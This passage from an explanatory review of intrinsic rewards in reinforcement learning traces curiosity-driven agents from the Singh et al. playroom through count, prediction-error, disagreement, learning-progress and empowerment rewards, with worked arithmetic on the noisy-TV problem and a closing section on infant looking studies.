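After a few surprising flicks, Q_B gives a high value to returning to the switch. Each return improves the option's policy and its model, and the better model reduces the reward. Eventually something else has a higher value and the agent moves on. The agent can become interested in the switch again, because the model stores a separate prediction for each state. The light is surprising again if it comes on in a state the agent has not met before, perhaps because music is playing for the first time.

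The published listing of the algorithm appears to contain an error. Its loop for updating the option models covers every option except the one for the event that has just happened. If the program followed this listing, the light-on model would not be updated at the step from which it could learn that flicking the switch turns on the light. Its prediction would stay at 0, and the agent would receive the full reward τ for every flick. The program cannot have worked this way, because Singh and colleagues say in their text that the agent updates all its options and models together, and their results show the rewards shrinking. Soni and Singh, in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, repeat the exception in their summary of the algorithm. Anyone reproducing the method should include the event's own option in the loop.

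### How surprise fades

To see how quickly the agent loses interest, set τ to 1, the discount factor to 0.99 and the step size to 0.1. Suppose the switch always works, and every flick starts from the same state s. Each flick then moves P a tenth of the way from its current value towards 0.99. After n flicks,

P = 0.99 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

and the next flick earns 1 − P.

The last column of the table below gives the value of the flick in Q_B, with the same step size and no other rewards before or after it.

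| Flicks so far | Prediction P | Reward for the next flick | Value of flicking in Q_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reward eventually settles at 0.01 instead of 0. Even a perfectly reliable flick takes one step, so discounting keeps P from rising above 0.99.

The value of flicking rises at first because Q_B takes several flicks to reflect the reward. The value peaks after about ten flicks, then falls more slowly than the reward. After 20 flicks, the agent still values the action at more than twice the reward it will get from the next flick, and it can correct this estimate only by flicking again.

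Now suppose the switch works only half the time, and a failed flick blows a fuse, so the agent cannot try again until someone resets the room. Each success moves P towards 0.99 and each failure moves it towards 0, so P fluctuates around 0.495. The agent therefore receives a reward of about 0.5 each time the light comes on, however long it practises. This is a simple example of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent stays with events it can never learn to predict.

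The result is very different if a failed flick leaves everything as it was, so that the agent can simply try again. The model then moves P towards 0.99 after a success and towards 0.99 × P after a failure. It settles where

P = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 × P

which gives P = 0.495 / 0.505, or about 0.98. The reward falls to about 0.02, even though each flick is as unpredictable as before.

This happens because the option ends only when the light comes on, and the option model predicts where the option will end, not whether the next flick will work. The formula therefore rewards doubt about whether the skill will succeed reasonably soon, which is narrower than everyday surprise. If the switch worked one time in ten, the reward would settle at about 0.09. If it worked one time in a hundred, the reward would settle at about 0.5, because the expected wait would be much longer.

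The lecture slides *Intrinsically Motivated RL* list as a fault that the algorithm will chase unpredictable events forever. By this arithmetic, the criticism applies strongly to events the agent cannot retry or that very rarely succeed, but only weakly to a switch that needs a few attempts.

How much detail the agent's state description includes also matters, because P refers to one exact end state. In the playroom, the bell jumps to a random neighbouring square whenever it rings. Suppose the agent recorded the bell's new square, and four squares were equally likely. P for each would settle at about 0.25, and every ring would bring a reward of about 0.75 forever, although the bell never failed to ring. The actual agent's sensors report which objects are under its eye, hand and marker, not where everything in the room is, so the agent probably avoids this kind of endless surprise.

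### Fourteen steps to a monkey's cry

The playroom is a five-by-five grid. The agent has an eye, a hand and a visual marker, which it can place on a square as a pointer. It can move its eye to its hand, to the marker, to a random object, or one square in any of four directions. It can also move its hand or the marker to wherever its eye is. When both its eye and hand are on an object, it can act on that object, for example by flicking the switch, pressing a block or kicking the ball.

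Pressing the blue block turns music on, and pressing the red block turns it off. Both blocks look grey when the light is off. A kicked ball rolls in a straight line to the marker, and if it hits the bell, the bell rings once. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the music is on and the room is dark. So the agent has to turn on the light to find the blue block, then turn the light off again before the bell rings.

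| Skill | Elementary actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | Look at the switch, move the hand there, flick it | 3 |
| Turn on the music | Find the blue block, move the hand there, press it | 3 |
| Turn off the light | Find the switch, move the hand there, flick it | 3 |
| Ring the bell | Find the bell, put the marker on it, find the ball, move the hand there, kick it | 5 |

An agent that has already learned these four skills needs only four decisions instead of 14.

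The agent first learned to turn the light on and off. It did so many times, for less and less reward, before moving on to harder events. The monkey's cry came last, but the agent needed few rewarded occurrences to learn it because it had already learned the component skills. Singh and colleagues inspected the policies for the more complex events and found that these policies used the simpler options as steps.

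This order depended on how hard each event was to produce by accident and what the agent could already do. An agent acting at random will flick a switch long before it produces darkness, music and a ringing bell together. Once it has a light-on option, it can light the room with a single choice, which makes it much more likely to produce the next event by accident.

The agent still learned more slowly than a child learns to use a light switch. The learning curves for the individual skills extend over about 25 million actions.

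Singh and colleagues then added an extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out. They compared an agent that received only this reward with one that also received intrinsic reward and built skills. Both started with no knowledge of the task. On average over 100 repetitions, the second agent needed clearly fewer steps between cries.

They called the playroom a "toy" domain. They also wrote that their definition of intrinsic reward, which rewarded only unexpected salient events, was one of the simplest possible and could not explain what makes many kinds of exploration and manipulation interesting. A spinning top, for instance, can hold a child's attention long after the child knows it will spin.

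### Was it the surprise or the skills?

The second agent's advantage could have come from either its skills or its reward for surprise, since the first agent had neither. The experiment did not include an agent that built skills in the same way but received only the extrinsic reward.

Barto and Şimşek ran that comparison in 2005. One agent used only elementary actions, a second also learned skills, and a third learned skills and received intrinsic reward. They reported that the skills gave a great advantage, while the intrinsic reward did not improve performance. Weighting it heavily slowed learning.

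They described that experiment only in words, but plotted the results of a simpler one. The agent again received extrinsic reward for the monkey's cry, but turning on the music was now the only salient event, so it learned only one skill. Across 50 repetitions, the agent with the skill clearly outperformed the agent without it. Rewarding surprise added only a small improvement. Of the three values of τ tested (1, 5 and 10), larger ones did worse.

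This changes what the 2004 result shows, since the second agent did not need a reward for returning to a salient event, at least for this task. Salient events still mattered because each one prompted the agent to create an option. Intra-option learning then let it improve that option from whatever experience it had.

Barto and Şimşek identified two faults in the reward. First, it was too persistent. The agent kept placing a high value on certain actions long after the surprise had gone. The worked example shows the same lag, where the value of flicking is still 0.28 when the next flick will earn only 0.13. An agent that acts on the old value keeps returning to the switch instead of looking for the monkey.

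Second, the reward did not spread well to actions further from the event, probably partly because of how Q_B learns. After the first flick, the value of flicking is 0.1. The next time the agent moves its hand to the switch, the value of that movement rises by only 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Value moves back one action at a time, and by the time much of it reaches the earlier actions, the surprise that produced it has largely faded.

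As an alternative, Barto and Şimşek rewarded changes in the option models. At each step, the agent received the increase in P, the model's prediction for reaching an option's event, summed over all options and their starting states. The agent gained reward when a skill became more reliable or faster, and lost reward when the prediction fell.

The faulty switch shows why this might work better. If the agent gets no second try, P hovers around 0.495. A success raises P by about 0.05 and a failure lowers it by about as much, so the average reward for pursuing the event is zero. With a reliable switch, the first flick brings a reward of 0.099, each later flick brings slightly less, and the total for that starting state never exceeds 0.99. This is a form of reward for learning progress, the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills improve.

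In the simplified playroom, the new reward helped early in learning but later became a distraction, because the agent kept earning reward for changes in its models as well as for the monkey's cry. Barto and Şimşek concluded that defining an effective intrinsic reward was harder than they had first thought.

They also argued that the method should not be judged by speed on a single task, since time spent playing with a light switch will naturally delay the one task that is currently rewarded. This is a fair point about the method's purpose, but it does not resolve the problem with the original result, which Singh and colleagues had presented as an advantage on exactly such a task. To test the broader claim, researchers would need to give agents a period of play and then measure how well they learn a range of new tasks.

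### Two robots

Stout and colleagues tried the algorithm in a simulated world somewhat closer to robotics. A robot started in a dark room with wall panels that controlled the lights and a door. Using a charger in the next room rang a bell and earned an extrinsic reward, while every time step carried a small penalty. The researchers returned the robot to the first room every 250 steps.

By about 2,500 steps the robot could reliably turn the light on and off. At around 12,500 steps it discovered how to open the door and reach the charger. By the end of the 25,000 steps it consistently turned on the light, opened the door and charged itself. It had also learned that turning off the light and closing the door were not worth the effort.

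The skills again appeared roughly in order of difficulty. But Stout and colleagues had no comparison agent without intrinsic reward, so the experiment cannot show how much surprise contributed. They also recognised that rewarding failed predictions could trap an agent in parts of the world it cannot learn to predict. They acknowledged, too, that the method was not suited to learning directly from the large, continuous stream of data from a physical robot's sensors.

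Soni and Singh applied the algorithm to a physical robot, the Sony Aibo, which resembles a small dog. They put it in a play area about 1.2 metres square with a pink ball, a loudspeaker and a person. The robot began with much more than elementary movements, because its designers had already programmed it to look for the ball, approach it, capture it between its front legs, check that it was still there, and walk towards a sound. The three salient events were getting the ball, arriving at the sound, and arriving at the sound with the ball.

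The extrinsic task was to take the ball to the loudspeaker and then to the person, who rewarded the robot with a pat on the back. The ball often rolled away, so the robot had to learn to check for it and fetch it again.

The robot attempted this task under three conditions. In the first, it received only extrinsic reward and created no new options. In the second, it also received intrinsic reward and learned an option for each of the three events. In the third, it received only extrinsic reward but started with the options it had learned in the second.

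Learning the options did not noticeably slow the robot down in the second condition. Its interest in just reaching the sound faded, and it moved on to bringing the ball there. In the third condition, it quickly learned to complete the task and did so fairly consistently afterwards.

The third condition comes closest to the original idea of collecting skills first and using them later. Its result is encouraging, but the robot had already practised the same task while learning those options, so some of the benefit may have come from preparing for this particular task. Soni and Singh also plotted only one sequence of successes for each condition. The experiment is better evidence that the learned options are useful than that surprise is the way to acquire them.

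### Practising for later

In the last of these follow-ups, *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, Şimşek and Barto (2006) asked a different question: how should an agent behave if its only purpose for now is to learn a good policy for later use? Such an agent needs the experiences that will teach it most about how to collect extrinsic reward later, and it does not need to collect that reward while it practises.

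They said plainly that the intrinsic reward of 2004 had not proved effective at directing an agent towards such experiences. Their replacement keeps the idea of separating behaviour from skill and makes the separation stricter. One value function records how good each state is for the task or skill being learned. A second decides where the agent goes during practice, and it ignores extrinsic reward altogether. It learns from this signal instead:

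intrinsic reward = p + Σₛ [best value so far for s, after this step − best value so far for s, before it]

The sum covers all states, and p is a small penalty for each action, set at −0.005 in the experiments. An agent earns reward when its estimate of a state's value exceeds its previous record for that state. If an estimate falls and then recovers, the recovery earns no reward, so ordinary fluctuations cannot sustain the reward indefinitely. Once the estimates stop improving, only the penalty remains, which gives the agent a reason to practise elsewhere.

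The method depends on low initial estimates. If the agent started with high estimates for every state, learning would only lower them and earn the agent no reward.

Şimşek and Barto first tested the idea in a maze with several exits worth different amounts. They compared it with random exploration, with always taking the least-tried action, and with a version that received only the penalty. Averaged over 30 trials, the new reward led to better policies with less experience. The agent stayed in the areas where its value estimates were improving, rather than wandering at random or sweeping through the maze systematically. This spread information about the exits to its value estimates for the rest of the maze.

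A second test examined how well the agent learned a skill. In a world of two rooms, the agent first practised an option for reaching the doorway between them. It then had 60,000 steps to earn extrinsic reward by travelling repeatedly from the first room to a corner of the second. A badly learned option can be worse than none, because the agent may waste time following it. Over 100 trials, the agent needed much less experience to reach the best performance when the new reward guided its practice than it did with the alternatives. With the new reward, it also never learned an option that made it perform worse than it would have with elementary actions alone.

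This is better evidence for intrinsic reward than the 2004 comparison, because the agents being compared were learning the same skill and differed only in how they explored. But Şimşek and Barto made the problem easier by assuming that the agent would recognise the doorway as a useful target the first time it got there. Both test worlds were also small, and in the second the agent had only one skill to learn. With several skills to practise, an agent could add their intrinsic rewards together or work on one skill at a time. Şimşek and Barto thought working on one at a time might be closer to what people do, but they left open which approach to use and when practice should stop.

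## Which signals make an agent usefully curious?

The 2004 intrinsic reward did little to speed up the playroom agent's learning. Researchers had already proposed other signals, and have proposed dozens since. Some measure how new or surprising an event is. Others measure what the agent is learning from it, or how much control the agent has.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two of the basic signals in 1991. One rewards an agent for errors in its predictions, and the other for reducing those errors. As Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014) recount in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later divided intrinsic rewards into knowledge-based ones, which depend on what the agent finds out, and competence-based ones, which depend on what it learns to do. Oudeyer's group also adapted Schmidhuber's reward for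 reducing errors to robots. From 2017, Deepak Pathak, Yuri Burda and their colleagues made prediction-based rewards practical for agents that learn from images.

### Counting and predicting

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. If the agent has visited a state s a total of n(s) times, it receives

intrinsic reward = 1/√n(s)

A count-based bonus can pay an agent 1/√n(s) for visiting state s, where n(s) is the number of visits so far, including the current one. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Some designers use 1/n(s), which fades faster. Both versions need a table with an entry for every state, which is easy in a small grid. In video, nearly every frame differs from all earlier frames by at least a few pixels, so nearly every frame would count as new. Designers can instead use a pseudo-count, which gives a new frame a count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.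 They can also reward the agent according to the distance between a new frame and its nearest neighbours in memory.

Prediction error requires a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. If the model predicts f(s, a) after action a in state s, and the agent actually arrives in s′, then

intrinsic reward = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

This is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. Some world models give a probability for each outcome instead of a single guess, and the reward is then the surprise:

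intrinsic reward = −ln p(s′ | s, a)

An event the model was certain of earns 0, an event with an even chance earns 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred event earns 4.6. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

If the model has to predict every pixel, small, irrelevant details can dominate the error. The usual solution is to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and predict those. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues learned features by training a network to work out from two images which action the agent had taken between them. These features mostly describe things the agent can affect, so they tend to leave out passing clouds and rustling leaves.

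Burda, Edwards and colleagues (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018) tested prediction error as a reward in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, without giving the agents any game score. With features learned from actions, the curious agent scored more than a random one in 75% of the Atari games. Features from a network with fixed random weights did almost as well, at 70%. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, each broken brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times, so the agent learned to stay alive.

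These scores partly reflect game design. Designers usually put points where a player who looks for new things will find them, as Burda and colleagues acknowledge. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than a random one.

Random network distillation, introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018), uses prediction error to measure novelty without predicting the future. One neural network, g, has fixed random weights and turns any observation into a list of numbers. A second network, ĝ, learns to reproduce g's output on the observations the agent has met.

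intrinsic reward = ‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training examples, so a large error suggests that the observation is new. Rewarding the agent for this error works like a count of how often it has seen similar images, and it takes little compute. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the first points come only after a long series of correct moves, the best agent combined this reward with the game score and often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

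### One hundred random images

In the standard form of the noisy-TV problem, an agent that maximises surprise has a permanent reason to watch a screen showing random images. If the screen shows one of 100 equally likely images at every step, the agent can learn these odds but cannot predict which image comes next. Its surprise therefore settles at −ln(1/100) = ln 100, or about 4.6, at every step. A picture that never changes soon gives the agent almost no reward.

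Squared prediction error has the same fault. A network trained to predict the next image learns to output the average of all 100, a grey blur. Every actual image differs from the blur, so the error never disappears.

Two other quantities, information gain and learning progress, do shrink toward zero as views accumulate. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, which here are its estimates of how often each image appears. The agent has 99 independent frequencies to estimate, since the last one follows from the others, and after n views the average gain from the next view is roughly 99/(2n) nats. Learning progress, here the fall in average surprise from one more view, is roughly 99/(2n²).

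| Average reward for the next view | After 1,000 views | After 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 4.65 | 4.61 |
| Information gain | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Learning progress | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| Count bonus, 1/√n for each image | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The count bonus lies in between. After 10,000 views of the random screen, the agent has seen each image about 100 times, so each still earns a bonus of 1/√100 = 0.1. A fixed scene seen 10,000 times earns 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Both bonuses keep shrinking, but the random screen always earns ten times as much as a fixed scene watched for just as long.

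Random network distillation also works with only 100 images. The next image is random, but the first network always gives the same output for a given image, so the second network can learn all 100 outputs. This fails if the screen shows static. A screen of 200 black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice, and neither the count bonus nor the distillation reward has to fade.

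Burda and colleagues tested the problem in their study of 54 environments. They placed an agent in a simulated maze with nine rooms and gave it an extrinsic reward only for reaching the last room. Without a curiosity reward, the agent never found that room. With an added reward for prediction error, it usually learned to get there every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually succeeded. Features learned from the agent's actions did not solve the problem, because the agent was causing the randomness.

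A curious agent can also be trapped by events that are not random but are too hard for its model to predict. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm shaking a bunch of keys. The laws of physics determine where each key will land, but the robot's model may never be good enough to predict it, in which case the keys are as unpredictable to the agent as a random screen.

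### Paying for what can still be learned

Information gain would avoid most of these traps, but computing it exactly means keeping a probability for every possible version of the world model. Pathak and colleagues approximate it by training several models, usually five, and rewarding disagreement between them:

intrinsic reward = average of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction. Each model starts with different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. Their predictions differ in places the agent has hardly visited, because the models have had little data to learn from there. In front of the random screen, all five eventually predict the same grey blur, so the reward falls towards zero even though every prediction is wrong.

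Because disagreement does not depend on what actually happens next, the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it and plan towards places where its models disagree. However, it has to train and run five models instead of one.

What the information is about also matters. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent rewarded for information about the present state of the world. Each time this agent throws a fair die and looks at it, it learns which of six faces is up and gains ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. The random screen would likewise keep giving it ln 100 nats. Information gain fades only if the information is about how the world works, such as the odds of the die.

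Learning progress requires a single world model, but the agent has to compare its errors over time. Its simplest form takes the error on the latest observation before and after training on it:

intrinsic reward = error before training − error after training

Rewarding an agent for how much its model improves on the image it has just seen can go wrong when a screen shows random images. Suppose the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each image. The prediction error on that image falls by a tenth, so the agent earns a tenth of the error as reward every time, and the reward never fades. The next image undoes most of the improvement, but the formula does not count that loss. To measure real progress, the agent has to compare older and newer versions of its model on observations that neither has trained on.

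In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) do this without storing an old copy of the world model. They train a second network to predict how large an error the previous version would have made.

intrinsic reward = expected error of the previous version − error of the current version

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and the current version of the model has not yet trained on the observation. On pure noise, the reward is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averages zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero when there is no information gain and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Burda and colleagues had avoided learning progress because earlier methods of measuring it required a lot of computation, but this method needs only one additional network.

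It still has a drawback in environments without noise. In one test, a simulated car in a valley had an extra action that froze its true position and replaced its readings with random ones. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited.

| Reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
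| Learning progress | 76% | 67% |
| Disagreement between models | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error, features learned from actions | 91% | 13% |

Without noise, agents rewarded for learning progress explored less than agents rewarded for disagreement. With noise, they explored slightly more, but each figure is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied by more than this difference. The effect in the last row is much clearer, where a reward that was among the best without noise almost stopped exploration once the agent could generate noise itself.

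Another remedy is to estimate how much of the error will always remain and subtract it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network, which they call a critic, to make this estimate for each state and action. (It has nothing to do with the critic that awards reward in Singh and colleagues' diagram.)

intrinsic reward = current error − estimated error that training cannot remove

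They argue that learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it, so the critic can steer the agent away from noise early on. In their experiment, the critic estimated the noise to within 5% after 400 steps.

The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each square in one half showed its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well each agent's world model predicted the fixed patterns.

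| Reward | Final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress, before and after one training step | 2.94 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true amount of noise | 1.74 |

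A model that guessed grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned nothing about the learnable half of the world. The two results for random network distillation show how much depends on the input. It counted every random pattern as new when its input was the pixels, but there were only 900 squares to learn when its input was the agent's position.

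Learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the difficulty of judging progress reliably from one observation, and the flaw in the before-and-after formula may have contributed. Random movement was also unusually hard to beat because the grid had no walls, so a wandering agent soon reached the learnable half. Random movement would do much worse in a maze with locked doors. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain, since neither visit counts nor random movement takes into account what is learnable.

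*Beyond Noisy-TVs* and *Curiosity-Critic* each favour the method they introduce, but they agree that raw prediction error fails badly when an agent can find noise, and that subtracting the unlearnable part of the error helps. Some researchers now build this into the definition of curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four features that recur in computational accounts: a model that learns to predict the environment, updates to that model during interaction, a reward for the model's improvement, and action choices that depend on that reward. Strictly applied, the third feature would exclude both visit counts and raw surprise.

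### Rewards for control

Competence-based rewards measure what an agent can bring about. The best-known is empowerment, the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry into the next state:

empowerment of s = max over action probabilities of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H is entropy, or average surprise. The first term is high when many things could happen next. The second is high when the outcome is still uncertain after the agent chooses an action. Empowerment is therefore highest where the agent can reach many outcomes and knows which action leads to each.

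Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In the middle, the four moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the robot where it is. Only three outcomes are possible, so empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment will tend to leave the corner.

Calculating the maximum is difficult, so programs often use an approximation. One network, q, looks at the states before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The reward at each step is

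intrinsic reward = ln q(a | s, s′) − ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the policy chose that action. The reward is high if the action was hard to guess beforehand and easy to identify afterwards.

The random screen does not attract this agent, because none of the agent's actions affects what appears, but a working television does. If the agent has a remote control with 100 buttons, each for a different channel, and presses them at random, each press earns ln 1 − ln(1/100) = 4.6, the same reward the surprise-seeking agent got from the random screen. This reward does not fade either, because the agent still gets it after learning perfectly what each button does. Belikov calls the general problem "camping on a toy" and compares it to the pull of computer games.

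Belikov suggests making camping unsustainable by having every action use energy and a low battery make the motors unreliable. The agent's control would then decline as it plays, giving it an intrinsic reason to recharge without a direct reward for doing so. He proposes experiments on this idea but does not report any.

Looking only one step ahead creates another problem. Suppose a lamp comes on only if the agent's last two button presses were different. If the first press was random and the agent does not remember it, the second press alone gives no control over the lamp, so one-step empowerment is zero, even though empowerment over both presses together is one bit. Longer horizons solve this, but the number of action sequences grows quickly. With four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten steps.

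Skill discovery extends the idea from single actions to whole patterns of behaviour. In a method called Diversity Is All You Need, the program picks a random skill number z at the start of each episode and gives it to the policy. A second network tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits, and the agent receives

intrinsic reward = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

With 50 equally likely skills, the agent earns a reward of ln 50, or about 3.9, for reaching a state from which the network can identify the skill with certainty, and 0 for a state that reveals nothing about the skill. Over time, this reward increases the mutual information between skills and states, which is how much each reveals about the other. Skill 7 might become going to the north wall and skill 8 going to the east wall. A separate term keeps the actions within each skill varied, so the network has to recognise a skill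 by where it leads rather than by a distinctive movement.

Unlike the 2004 algorithm, skill discovery does not need designers to list the salient events. But the skills only have to be distinguishable, and Belikov shows that this may require very little exploration. An agent that starts at the centre of a large circle and observes its exact position can divide the circle into 50 slices, one for each skill. It then performs each skill by taking one small step into the matching slice and stopping. Every skill is perfectly recognisable, but the agent has explored almost nothing. Adding more skills only makes the slices thinner. The reward also does not teach the agent to combine its skills, which is mainly how the playroom agent used them.

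### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Most studies compare a few of these rewards in their own choice of agent and environment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 of them in the same agent. Nine belong to what the paper calls the curiosity family, including prediction error, disagreement, learning progress and random network distillation. Another four reward the agent for reaching states unlike those it remembers. The other eleven are competence-based, mostly versions of empowerment or skill discovery.

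The agent used DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains policies on 15-step sequences generated by that model. During exploration, only the intrinsic reward guided the agent's behaviour. A separate network learned to predict a task's reward from the same experience, without affecting exploration or the world model. Keller and colleagues then trained a new policy for the task entirely inside the world model and tested it in the real environment. The agent had never practised the task there, so a good result depended on its having explored what the task required.

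The first tests covered 25 control tasks, such as making a simulated body walk, swing or balance. The agents sensed their joints and movements directly instead of seeing images. After 1 million steps of exploration, the curiosity family of rewards performed best, and the disagreement reward was among the best in that family. Many rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task itself.

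Craftax was much harder. It is a survival game, like a simplified *Minecraft*, in which a player has to gather wood and stone, make tools and stay alive. The agents saw only images and explored for 5 million steps. The best agent reached 51% of the task-trained reference's score. Plain prediction error did particularly well, but many of the competence-based and memory-distance rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks no longer helped.

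Prediction error may have done so well because the game had no "noisy TV", a source of randomness that an agent can't learn to predict. Burda and colleagues also saw no noisy-TV problem in ordinary video games. Keller and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that simple curiosity works in mostly learnable worlds, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle noise.

The researchers suspect that the competence-based rewards did badly because mutual information is hard to estimate from images, though they did not test this explanation directly. They also simplified some of the rewards to fit the common agent. For instance, they calculated one version of empowerment only one step ahead and did not search for the best action probabilities, so its poor results do not show that empowerment calculated in full would do equally badly.

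More elaborate rewards were often no better than simple ones. Keller and colleagues compared related methods by how much exploration improved later learning, as a percentage of the task-trained agent's score, and averaged the results over nine combinations of environment and world model. Plain prediction error gave a gain of 17.7%. Adding features learned from the agent's actions reduced the gain to 12.8%, perhaps because the world model already supplied good features. Disagreement gave 19.8%, while a more complicated measure of the same kind of uncertainty gave 10.7%.

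Memory was an exception. The random network distillation reward produced a gain of 20.1%. Never Give Up, which multiplies that reward by how new a state is within the current episode, produced 23.8%. Proto-RL, which rewards distance from remembered states, produced the largest gain, 25.8%. Curiosity was the strongest family overall, but for some purposes the best reward came from another family.

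### Reusable knowledge and reusable skills

A good world model should help with tasks that nobody had in mind during exploration. To test this, Keller and colleagues let agents explore an environment with a simulated two-legged walker, whose usual task is to stand up. They used the resulting world models to train policies for standing, walking and running. For comparison, they did the same with a model built from the experience of an agent that had learned only to stand. Curiosity again gave the best results, and the competence-based rewards did badly when the agents had to learn from images.

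Success was less complete in a simulated kitchen. The agents explored in the setup for a kettle task, and Keller and colleagues tested whether the agents' models also supported other tasks, such as using a light switch and sliding a cabinet open. Some tasks transferred well; random network distillation, for example, led to complete success with the microwave. But none of the 24 rewards led to a policy that could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner, at 20%.

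In a further test, Keller and colleagues let the agents practise the new task. They discarded each agent's old task policy, kept its world model and stored experience, and gave it 500,000 steps of Craftax with the game's reward. An agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8.

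That sixfold reduction does not include the 5 million steps of exploration. For a single task, the agent that explored first took 5.5 million steps in total, compared with 3.1 million for the agent that did not. If exploration saved as many steps on every later task, the agent that explored first would have used fewer steps in total by the end of the second. This fits Barto and Şimşek's argument that researchers should judge play by how it helps with many tasks, but Keller and colleagues did not measure the reduction over a series of tasks in Craftax.

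In all these tests, agents carried over knowledge about how the world works, but their new task policies inherited no skills from exploration. An agent might have spent a million steps perfecting 50 distinct ways of moving, but its score would reflect only what its world model had learned from those movements. The low scores of the skill-based rewards therefore show that practising distinguishable skills was often a poor way to gather knowledge, not that the skills were useless. The playroom agent and Soni and Singh's robot dog benefited because they could use their old skills as single steps in a new task.

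Training a policy for too long in an incomplete model can make it less able to adapt. Keller and colleagues varied how long a new policy trained in the model before starting the real task. For the walker, more training improved performance both immediately and after further practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 training updates improved the policy's first attempts but weakened its later adaptation. With 500,000 updates, the first attempts were no better and adaptation was much worse. Their explanation is that the model could simulate familiar situations accurately but not the later stages of the game, so the policy became committed to the familiar part of the world.

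An agent meant to learn skills may need a different signal from one meant to learn a world model. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a comparison by Santucci and others in which a system chose which of several skills to practise. Signals based on improvement in the skill itself worked better than signals based on errors in predicting the effects of actions, or on reductions in those errors. The experiment still missing for world models, Keller and colleagues suggest, is to have the model predict where whole skills lead, as an option model does, and then have the agent use those skills to plan new tasks.

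## Do children and adults choose goals the way these agents do?

Singh and colleagues modelled their playroom agent partly on children's play. Later experiments partly support the comparison. Babies explore objects that have surprised them, and older children and adults tend to pick activities that are new to them or that they are getting better at. But no single reward signal explains all these findings. In most of the experiments, people chose among activities a researcher had set up, while children at play often make up their own.

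### Neither too simple nor too complex

An agent rewarded for surprise should watch the least predictable thing it can find, but babies do not seem to. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of short animations in which a patterned box repeatedly rose and fell in front of a toy. Each time the box rose, the toy was either there or gone, with a probability that they set for each animation, from 0 to 1. The animation stopped when the infant looked away for a second.

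They measured surprise with a statistical model that began with no preference between the two outcomes and updated its estimate after each one. Suppose the toy has appeared four times out of four. The model estimates a 5/6 chance that it will appear again, so a fifth appearance gives log₂(6/5), or about 0.26 bits of surprise, while an empty box gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. After two appearances and two absences, either outcome gives 1 bit.

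Infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event carried about 1.25 bits of surprise, which means it had a 42% chance of happening. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was clearer in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each.

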